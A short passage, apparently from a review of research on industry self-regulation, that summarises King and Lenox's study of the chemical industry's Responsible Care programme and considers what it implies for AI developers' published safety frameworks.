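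King and Lenox (2000) studied practice more directly in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands. King and Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members once the programme was running. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

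The study concerns what companies did after making a promise, not whether they rewrote it, so it is more relevant to whether companies make commitments for show than to whether they loosen them. It also relied on a public register to which the US government required plants to report toxic releases. AI has no comparable register, and almost every leading developer has published a framework, so there is no obvious comparison group of developers that haven't.
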